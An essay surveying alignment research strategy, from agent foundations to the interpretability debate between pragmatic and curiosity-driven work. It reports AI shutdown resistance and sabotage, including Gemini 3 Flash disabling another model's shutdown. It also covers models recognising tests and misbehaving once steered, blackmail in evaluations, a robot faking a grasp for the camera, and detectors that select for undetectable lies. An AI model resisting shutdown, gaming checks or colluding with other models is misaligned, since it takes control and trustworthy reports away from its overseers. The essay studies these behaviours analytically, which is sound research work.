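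Wentworth also criticises MIRI for focusing too narrowly on the intended use of its theory. MIRI asked how to design an AI with certain good properties, but he thinks it should have asked how goal-directed systems, including bacteria and markets, work in general. For example, MIRI studied agents that copy themselves by asking what one proof system could prove about its successor. Wentworth sees such an agent as the simplest case of evolution, about which biologists already have plenty of data. He expects the more general theory to be easier to find and more useful.

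His forecasts have not done well. In 2021 he thought his plan had a better than even chance of working in time. He expected to have efficient algorithms for finding concepts ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, and he expected the field to share a set of questions and tools within about five years. In 2025 he and David Lorell were still publishing theorems about when two observers with different models of the world will share a concept.

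### Searching under the streetlight

By December 2024 Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would agree on such tools. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He gives two explanations. The first is selection. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for another subject. Bob picks an easy problem and gets results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and that two years later 5 are still working on the hard problems and 80 on the easy ones. About 94% of the field will then be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

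Wentworth's other explanation is that people flinch away from the hard problems. In his example, Carol is studying how to get an AI to report what it knows, and realises that the AI might tamper with the sensors that people use to check its answers. She briefly wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to an easier version. Wentworth thinks she will then find a respectable reason for the change. He mostly blames recruitment. Many newcomers arrive through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and he thinks most of them lack the technical skill to see a way into the hard problems. He would rather recruit people with about the skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who in his experience can often see one.

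The selection argument convincingly explains how a field can drift, but Wentworth admits that the easy problems might still be the right ones. Alice may also have been right to leave. The claim about flinching is harder to test, because he dismisses in advance any reasons people like Carol might give. He could cite the chess players who did not notice they were still looking at their first solution. But a theorist who returns to elegant mathematics because experiments are messy might be just as unaware of her reasons.

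Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped develop logical induction, spent about a decade on what he regards as the core of the alignment problem. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he urges newcomers to question even ideas that seem beyond question, such as what a concept is. He also advises them to invent complete proposals for a safe AI and work out why each must fail, perhaps five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He warns that the most important problems are hard to explain to others, which makes it harder to get funding or a job.

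Benson-Tilsen is also pessimistic about most theory. Ordinary science, he writes, is "great and is also too slow to solve alignment". In a comment, he imagines trying to reach the Moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, most agent foundations research is like mathematicians playing with ideas that lead to calculus only after a very long time. He thinks that stopping the development of advanced AI is more important, and that making people more intelligent is a better investment than alignment research. So he accepts that the problem needs new concepts, but doubts that researchers will find them in time by working in the usual way.

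### Working with the systems people build

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, made the best-known case for the other side in his 2016 essay "Prosaic AI alignment". He thought people might build human-level AI with the methods they already had, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. In that case it could arrive soon, so work done now would matter most. Researchers would also know roughly what kind of system they had to align, which would give them a definite problem to work on. If they failed, they might at least learn why, which would help persuade others to be careful.

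Later developments have supported his main assumption. The leading AI systems of 2026 are still large neural networks, and companies train them with methods developed directly from those of 2016. MIRI itself reported in 2024 that the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 had made some of its staff think it more plausible that dangerous AI would need few or no new ideas.

Christiano's own experiments show what this approach can achieve. In 2017 he and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips of the robot and picked the better one in each pair. One program learned to predict these choices, and the robot then practised what the program rated highly. The robot needed about 900 choices, which the person made in less than an hour. Companies later used the same basic method to train language models to follow instructions.

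The same research also exposed a weakness. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look as if the robot was holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. Someone on Christiano's side can say that the experiment revealed a problem and let people fix it within the project. Wentworth can say that the fix helped only because people could still work out what had happened, and that Carol was worried about cases where they can't.

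Experiments are also valuable because people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning. If each step of an informal argument has a 95% chance of being right, a chain of 20 independent steps has only a 36% chance of being right throughout. Mathematical proof removes this danger from the theorems, but not from the choice of definitions. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, writes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that his field doesn't quite fit the description of either science, which checks theories against observations, or mathematics, which needs no connection with reality. A theorist can keep proving results without learning whether any of them matters for a real AI.

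Theorists reasonably reply that observations of today's systems are good evidence about near-future ones only if the two are similar enough, and that an experiment on today's systems can't establish that similarity by itself. But a theory that nobody has tested on any system gives even less reason for confidence. Wentworth accepts this and counts getting a theory to work in practice as part of understanding it.

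### The institute changes course

MIRI, which once put research first, announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change". It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development. MIRI (2024) explained that by May it ranked policy, communications and technical governance research above technical alignment research.

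MIRI explained its reasons in full in a strategy update. It said that alignment researchers, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was needed. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. But politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI still thought a policy campaign was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any alternative.

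This retreat is weaker evidence against agent foundations than people sometimes assume. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI's main effort was a separate programme that relied heavily on engineering. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, described that programme in December 2020 as having "largely failed". MIRI kept its agent foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022. Its history is therefore evidence that alignment is hard, or that MIRI was bad at solving it, but only weak evidence that theory does worse than engineering.

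One staff member dissented from the new strategy in the update itself, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning and should hire more people to do experiments. A reader objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had looked for the ether for decades before Einstein did without it, and the reader thought a new concept might bring equally sudden progress in alignment.

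Few people have worked on the problem, which is a good reason not to conclude that it is impossible. The examples of sudden progress are weaker evidence, because they come from a list of successes. Newton and Darwin, two of the reader's other examples, also took longer than it seems. Newton published his theory of gravity about twenty years after his "year of wonders", and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* about twenty years after he thought of natural selection.

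### How much time theory needs

By the time-horizon reasoning applied earlier to research teams, stepping back is worthwhile if enough years remain, or if existing tools can't work at all and there is still time to find new ones. Beth puts the chance of reaching the Moon with existing ideas at roughly zero. Someone who thinks the same about alignment should favour even a slow and uncertain search for theory. Someone who thinks current methods might work would need a much longer horizon to justify the same choice.

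Past research gives a rough idea of how long theory takes to reach practice. In Project Hindsight, problem-oriented science took a median of nine years to be used in a weapon's design, which happens to match the median forecast of MIRI's researchers. If alignment theory took as long, only about half of the useful results published in 2023 would have reached engineers by 2032. Alignment theory may well take longer, because weapons designers knew which systems they were building.

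Wentworth wrote in 2021 that he would not change his approach much until advanced AI was 18 to 24 months away. Waiting that long seems reckless only if theory is useless until it is complete, and he expected partial results to help with *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why. If he had been right, he could have stopped before finishing the theory and lost little. His strategy therefore depends on how soon partial theory becomes useful, and his forecast for 2022, which proved wrong, is a reason to doubt that this happens soon.

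Researchers don't know when advanced AI will arrive, so they should plan for more than the date they think most likely. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests weighing the probability of each scenario by how much one's work would achieve in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI will arrive in either 3 years or 20. A theorist would achieve 10 units of good in the longer case and nothing in the shorter, while an experimenter would achieve 3 in either. Someone who thinks the shorter case is 60% likely should still choose theory, which would achieve 4 units on average. Experiments become the better choice only if the shorter case is more than 70% likely.

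*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* is much more pessimistic. It argues that another decade of ordinary research is unlikely to settle the problems that would remain after alignment, such as how to treat AI systems that might be conscious. Philosophers have made little progress on comparable questions in 300 years, and a mistake about even one of these problems could be disastrous. If there were five and researchers had an independent 30% chance of solving each in time, they would have about a 0.2% chance of solving them all. The essay favours pausing AI development, though it also considers having AI systems do the research.

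In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) suggests that people should start even on theories they could not finish for decades, because AI systems may be able to take over the research. With a half-finished theory, those systems would know what to work on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters.

One critic commenting on Nesov's post guessed that short timelines still make such work about ten times less valuable. Another pointed out that the AI doing the research might be misaligned. Theoretical work also takes time away from work on existing systems or policy, and passing a mistaken theory to an AI could entrench the mistake. Nesov's argument shows that a theory need not be finished before advanced AI arrives. But it works best for theories that people have already made clear enough for someone else to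 continue, and it assumes that somebody can tell whether the continuation is good.

### Who does the theory now

Research on agent foundations is now spread across several small groups. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations*, a list of forum posts, includes announcements of conferences at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026, a fellowship run by Dovetail, and the launch of AIXI Labs in July 2026. Demski announced in August 2024 that he was leaving MIRI and looking for funding. Much of the money for this research has come from private donors who worry about advanced AI, but governments now pay for some alignment theory too. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched a fund of more than £15 million for theoretical and experimental alignment research.

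Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician, leads one of the more technical lines of work. It includes a theory of learning when the truth is not among the hypotheses the learner can consider, as is normal for any real agent. She published in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* in 2025 and produced three papers on predicting sequences between April and September 2026. These are results in mainstream learning theory, but they are still some way from a method for making a particular AI system safe.

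Researchers outside the original circle have also taken up some of MIRI's ideas. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses a problem in training several AI agents together. The standard mathematics treats an agent as separate from its environment, but here each agent is part of the environment the others are trying to predict. The paper borrows *embedded agency* from Demski and Garrabrant, so that each agent predicts its own behaviour as well as everyone else's. An agent can then treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do, so if it notices that it is about to cooperate, it has some reason to expect them to cooperate too.

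This is the clearest recent sign that the theory has supplied concepts other people want. The framework may help explain when AI agents will cooperate, but their cooperation is not always good for people. Two agents that ought to check each other's work could use the same reasoning to collude.

### What a theorem prover can do for theory

In 2026, AI proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. How much this ability speeds up a theoretical research programme depends largely on how much of the work consists of proving things. A programme that once needed thirty years might need only a few if nearly all of that time would have gone to proofs. But if a programme would take ten years, with two spent on proofs and eight on finding the right definitions, even instant proofs would shorten it only to eight.

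Logical induction shows why finding definitions can be the harder part. Garrabrant and colleagues write that a major obstacle in their subject is that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Philosophers had proposed many desirable properties since 1950, but no single criterion that implied them. Once someone had thought of requiring a market that fast traders can't exploit, the remaining question was whether any algorithm could meet that requirement. An AI system from 2026 might well have answered that quickly. It is much less certain that the system would have thought of the requirement, especially as Epoch's models did badly when they had to invent a new training method.

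But proofs can also help people choose definitions. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed another way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Will Sawin and Demski proved that no computer could even approximate it, which ruled it out as a model for a real machine. A theorist with a fast prover could test dozens of candidate definitions this way and drop those with unacceptable consequences. Faster proofs would then shorten part of the eight years as well as the two. She would still not know whether the surviving definitions described the AI systems that companies build.

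Theorists also need access to the best systems. In the discussion of Nesov's post, Wentworth predicted that models nearly as good as the best would stay available to the public, so theorists would not have to persuade AI companies to take an interest. Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies would keep much of their computing power for their own research. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from a system it had not released, which supports Teixeira's view for now.

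The same systems can also speed up the development of more powerful AI. If they halve both the time theorists need and the time left before that AI arrives, theorists are no closer to finishing in time. They gain only if AI speeds up their work more than it speeds up AI development. Proofs are one of the few parts of alignment research where that seems likely, because a computer can check a proof without running an experiment.

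## The dispute over curiosity in interpretability research

Unlike theorists in agent foundations, interpretability researchers can test their ideas on systems that companies already sell, but they have had a similar argument about how closely to tie their work to a practical goal.

Many interpretability researchers work on *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal numbers. Its most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a network completely, so that people could read its workings as a programmer reads code. On 1 December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had given up this aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team wrote that it was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own, and that it would now try to "directly solve problems on the critical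 path" to making advanced AI go well. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast earlier that year, had already reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

The team had always hoped to make AI safer, but in practice it had mostly pursued general understanding and trusted that this would prove useful. In Stokes's terms, it was moving from Pasteur's box towards Edison's.

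### A real goal and a proxy for it

Under the new method, a project starts from a real goal, which the team calls a North Star. One example is stopping future AI models from behaving differently when people test them. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researchers choose a proxy task on a current model. They consider a proxy good if succeeding at it would make them more confident of progress towards the goal. They try the simplest techniques first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and invent new ones only when those fail.

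The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the network's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation. The difference is a list of numbers called a *steering vector*. When the researchers subtracted this vector from the network's activity during the tests, Claude misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did this without knowing in detail how the network recognises a test. Google DeepMind admits that the vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would itself have caused some of the misbehaviour, but doubts that this happened.

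Researchers on the team may still follow their curiosity, within limits. They start with a subject that is likely to matter, explore freely for a fixed period, and then look for an objective task to test what they think they have found. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. A researcher who hasn't found such a task by the end of the period may extend it once.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin worked roughly in this way when they compared a model trained to reason step by step with the model it was made from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to correct itself. The original model could also correct itself fairly well once given the "Wait", so Venhoff and Arcuschin guessed that it mainly lacked the ability to tell when to go back. To test this, they built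 a hybrid in which the original model did the writing and the reasoning model only signalled when to go back. The hybrid recovered a good part of the reasoning model's performance. They got the idea for this test only after exploring how the two models differed.

The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that advanced AI will arrive in two to five years. But it would favour frequent feedback even with 20 years left, because it believes that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that people can check. This is true only if the checks reward the right steps, which they don't do when the objective is deceptive.

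The team discusses a related danger, *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test made up of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people without writing anything like that. The team advises researchers to keep looking for such gaps and to replace any measure that no longer tracks the goal. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when the goal concerns systems that do not exist yet.

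### Improving the wrong number

Much of the team's evidence comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders. A network represents a piece of text as long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything by itself because it helps to represent many different concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to rewrite each list as a sum of a few readable parts. To use invented numbers, suppose that a network's activity is (6, 2, 4) when it processes a French recipe. If the autoencoder has learned a "French" part, (1, 0, 2), and a "cooking" part, (2, 1, 0), it can describe the activity as two of each:

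2 × (1, 0, 2) + 2 × (2, 1, 0) = (6, 2, 4)

Real autoencoders may have anywhere from 16,000 to a million parts to choose from, and use perhaps a hundred at a time. Nobody tells them what the parts should mean. If *x* is the original list, *x̂* is the rebuilt one and *k* is the number of parts used, training tries to minimise something like

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*k*

The first term is the error in rebuilding the list, and λ sets the penalty for using each additional part. Researchers then look at which texts activate a part and give it a label, such as "mentions of living rooms".

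In the first half of 2024, Nanda's team tried to reduce the error for a given number of parts. Eliminating the error would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how useful it was to reduce it. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that he didn't think he had learned much in those six months.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the tool could be used to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The standard method is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in the network's activity by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The team expected a detector based on a few readable parts to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training examples. They trained both kinds of detector on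 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, including some with new tricks for disguising harmful requests and some harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used only one of the autoencoder's parts could not learn the training examples. One that used about 20 parts learned them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, and further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

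Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets with tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to recognising whether one statement follows from another. They asked whether a researcher who could use sparse autoencoders as well as older methods would get better results than one who had only the older methods. For each dataset, the researcher picks the method that does best in a trial, then uses it on fresh examples. When data were plentiful, the autoencoder did best in the trial on 14 of the 113 datasets, and having it available slightly lowered the average score. An extra option can lower the score because a method sometimes does best in a trial by luck, then does worse than the alternatives on fresh examples. The autoencoders also gave no consistent benefit when data were scarce or unbalanced, and they did worse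 than ordinary probes when many of the labels were wrong.

The same researchers write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results "initially tricked" them. Each time, the autoencoder's advantage disappeared when they looked harder for a good simple method to compare it with. Their negative result is more convincing because they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

Autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers used them to find parts of a network's activity that indicate whether the network has facts about a named person or thing. Smith and colleagues also used them to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their training data differed in formatting, which a probe could have used to tell the prompts apart. Kantamneni and colleagues found, however, that simpler methods could also catch such flaws. The DeepMind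 team therefore moved most of its effort elsewhere but kept autoencoders as a tool.

This is good evidence for testing a method on real tasks, but it is a weak argument against curiosity, because the team spent the months it regrets on improving a metric. A researcher who had played with the autoencoders out of curiosity might have discovered sooner that they are most useful for exploring.

### When reading the reasoning was enough

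The team's best example of starting with simple methods is a study of shutdown. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had reported that some models sabotage their shutdown mechanism. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told the model to solve some maths problems, running a command to get each one, and to submit all the answers at the end. The third time it ran the command, a message warned that the next use would shut it down. If the model obeyed and asked for the next problem, it could not submit its answers. The researchers counted any other action as a failure to comply, even if the model was only trying to save its work first.

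| What the model's instructions said about shutdown | Complied at once in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

The researchers based the third version on the reasoning Gemini wrote in the runs where it had not complied with the second. Each time, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least not lose its progress. The clearer instructions also worked in 500 runs each with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When the shutdown message arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time, even without the clearer instructions.

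The researchers concluded, without needing to look inside the network, that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. They did not claim that their wording would always work. Even a perfect score in 1,000 runs does not rule out rare failures, because a model that resisted 0.3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never resisting in 1,000 runs.

One commenter thought the study had missed the point. He argued that a capable model will tend to work out that it should avoid shutdown, because staying switched on helps with almost any task. An instruction that prevents this in one case, he said, will not prevent all the other harmful things that might help the model finish a task. A member of the team replied that the results could be explained just by the model having been given a particular task that shutdown would interrupt. The commenter answered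 that this was the kind of reasoning he feared. Reading the model's reasoning had been enough to establish what changed its behaviour, and both sides agreed on that. It may not be enough to settle their disagreement about what the finding implied for other situations.

### Lenses pointed at the sky

The replies came mostly from people who knew the work well. Nanda, Lindsey and the computer scientist David Bau had all co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which came out at the start of the year. That December, workshop organisers asked Bau what he thought of the new approach, and he answered with a story about glass.

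Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, recounts that in 1600 the glassmakers of Murano in Venice were turning their finest glass into spectacles, which let people with failing sight keep working. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the next year, built his own, and improved the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian senators ships that were too far away to see with the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky and found moons circling Jupiter. Bau urged his colleagues to follow Galileo's example and ask what thinking is "even if there is no practical reason" to want an answer.

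A reader named Davi liked the essay but objected that Galileo hadn't been idly curious. Davi said Galileo had long worked on the deepest scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited his text to say more about the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. He added that he did not mean people should spend their days on "idle random musings".

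In the corrected story, Galileo's inquiry is still detached, because he had a question but no practical use in mind. But the story is weak evidence that such inquiry helps solve pressing problems. The practical trade supplied the tool for the science, and discovering the moons of Jupiter did nothing for people with poor sight, although the moons did later help mapmakers find longitude on land, a use Galileo proposed. Galileo would also have easily passed a two-week check, since he first saw the moons on 7 January 1610 and concluded within a week that they circled the planet.

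Bau also did not want every researcher to study the nature of thought. He divides his laboratory's goals into detecting deception by AI systems, helping people learn from AI, and answering scientific questions. He considers the second the most important, though he had come to defend the third.

### Could Newton have explained his plan?

In a comment on Google DeepMind's essay, former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the team's way of choosing projects. He argued that asking how each project will have an impact, or whether it will do so within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries. He thought it "nearly impossible" to say in advance how the greatest breakthroughs will change the world. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had thought of their theories, and considering only plans that would work within a decade.

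This is the premise that nobody can specify the missing tool, applied to whole research programmes. It is plausible for Newton and Darwin, but both examples were chosen from a list of successes, and neither man was trying to meet a deadline. Others, such as Diffie, have made major discoveries with a plan in mind.

Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's, replied that the "vast, vast majority of progress" comes from incremental work. He thought this work could greatly reduce the risks from AI even if no single piece solved the problem. Shah is probably right about how most progress happens, but that doesn't settle how to divide researchers between the two kinds of work. Even if 99 of every 100 advances are small, the other one may be worth more than the rest combined. To decide on a division, one would also need to know how many people looked for a breakthrough and found nothing.

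Ngo later said he regretted calling the approach he opposed "marginalist". He was mainly objecting to work that tries to persuade politicians instead of making AI safer, but he also wanted the people who do try to make it safer to do more science and less engineering. He thought the new interpretability was much more principled than most of the work he was criticizing, and that mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations were almost the only parts of AI safety research that seemed reliably good.

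Another commenter accepted that curiosity drives great discoveries, but pointed out that it had also driven most of the AI progress that people now worry about. Ngo answered that the early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, whereas the recent advances came from people who set that question aside and pursued measurable scores. Both have a point, because the people who developed neural networks had mixed motives. The commenter's objection differs from Shah's because it concerns whether the results of curiosity are safe, not whether curiosity works.

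### One experiment, two accounts of it

Google DeepMind uses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to explain how a project should move from a goal to a proxy task. But according to Lindsey, whose account the same essay reports, his team began by wondering what would happen if it steered the model towards "thinking" that it was in real use, and found that the model then resorted to blackmail more often in tests. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research.

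He also thinks the wrong target could have ruined this experiment. Several steering vectors stopped Claude from mentioning that it was being tested but did not increase blackmail, so the team had to investigate further. If it had just searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail, it might have found one that caused blackmail directly, which would have taught it nothing about how Claude behaves when it does not detect a test.

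Another project that Lindsey supervised, led by Christina Lu, started from the vague question of what the "Assistant" is, the character a chatbot presents to its users. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a definite goal, and eventually found that the main direction in which the network's activity varied corresponded to how much the model was acting as the Assistant. They could then ask whether keeping activity high along that direction made the model harder to trick into breaking its rules. A strict two-week limit with a single two-week extension might have ended the project before the researchers found anything. Google DeepMind's essay accepts that the project might have produced nothing if they had insisted on a proxy task from the start.

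The essay attributes the success of Lindsey's five-person team to good judgement and early access to new models, where there is much to find and few have looked. It therefore questions whether most researchers should copy him. That may be right, but Lindsey's successes, like Newton's, are not a fair sample, and the essay does not report how many of his team's explorations failed. The projects it cites in favour of its own method have the same problem.

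### The case for complete understanding

Four days after the team's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing for himself rather than the company, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares research without deep understanding to fixing a program by adding lines that print out what it is doing. Each experiment reveals a little, and the overall picture can mislead. He compares deep understanding to using a debugger, which shows at once which of your assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects advanced AI to look very different from today's models, and thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works.

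Gao still favours measurement. He wants researchers to show that they have found a *circuit*, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour, by disabling everything else and checking that the behaviour survives. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen components of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao reports that his group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But his group trained new models to be easy to interpret, so the comparison overstates the new method's advantage. He also says that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far.

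A commenter on Gao's essay argued that complete understanding is impossible, because a network contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and any part might contain something that makes an explanation wrong. If Gao would settle for less, the commenter saw little difference between his aim and the pragmatic one. Another commenter replied that pragmatic methods have a built-in limit. If developers use a lie detector to decide which models to keep, they will tend to keep models whose lies it can't detect. Someone who understood why a model lied might be able to remove the cause.

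*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another response from that December, proposes training AI assistants to do the interpreting. An assistant might learn to predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity, while being required to pass its findings through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. Researchers could measure the assistant's success, and in principle it would learn much more about the model than any person could. But people would depend on a second AI system to understand the first.

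In May 2026, Anthropic announced a tool that translates a network's activity into ordinary sentences. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, cites it as an example of what goes wrong when people judge research by its usefulness. Yogesh treats understanding and usefulness as separate measures of research, and fears that usefulness will crowd out understanding because its results are easier to see. Anthropic warned that nobody can tell which part of the activity led to a given sentence, and that the tool might describe something that isn't there. If so, it could mislead people who use it to monitor a model as well as people who want to understand one.

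The DeepMind team answered the general charge by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it. But the team admits that this was a flawed test of understanding, because the investigators could search a set of training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, and some could succeed with little more than a clever search.

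The two sides partly agree. The Google DeepMind team grants that undirected work may produce the most important insights and that its own time limits may sacrifice some of them. Its members disagree about how much undirected work the field should do, but they agree that some fraction of researchers should do it. Gao calls exploration "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs" and also considers feedback essential. The two sides mainly disagree about what one more researcher should do. The team thinks she should choose practical work, because researchers enjoy following their curiosity and too many already do so. It doesn't say how many do, and it finds it hard to tell whether too many people are working on complete reverse-engineering.

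### Results from 2026

The strongest new evidence for the team's view of sparse autoencoders comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tested them on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, so a team that measured only the variation would have thought it was doing well.

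The researchers also compared ordinary autoencoders on real networks with versions in which they had fixed some of the components at random values.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How easily people's labels fit the parts | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few parts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing a model's behaviour by editing parts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results pose a problem for both sides. They suggest that readable labels are poor evidence of understanding, but they also show that detecting concepts and changing behaviour, the kind of practical test the DeepMind team recommends, barely distinguished a trained tool from a partly random one. A practical task is informative only if researchers also check how well a much cruder method does on it, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.

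Later work on shutdown supports the team's explanation more than its remedy. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials that Palisade's researchers ran on thirteen models. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish a task, which fits the idea of a conflict between instructions. But some did so in up to 97% of trials even when the prompt explicitly told them not to interfere. The success of a clear instruction with Gemini, o3 and o4-mini therefore did not show that every model would comply with one. The DeepMind team had warned that behaviour in these tests was very sensitive to the exact prompt.

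Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports two further results that point in different directions. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of reaching a goal, and that business customers hardly ever write prompts that do. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language and still saw models act to keep other models from being shut down. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model after a history of friendly exchanges between the two. Uncertainty about whether a task or a shutdown command takes priority can't easily explain that. Several other explanations would fit the same behaviour, including imitation of stories about loyalty, and Gao expects a view of the network's workings to help most in such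 cases.

Gao's side has not yet shown that it can provide such a view for a large commercial model. He hopes to start with a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is also still pursuing mechanistic explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, its director calls the work "an ambitious bet" and describes plans to use these explanations to detect and correct misalignment.
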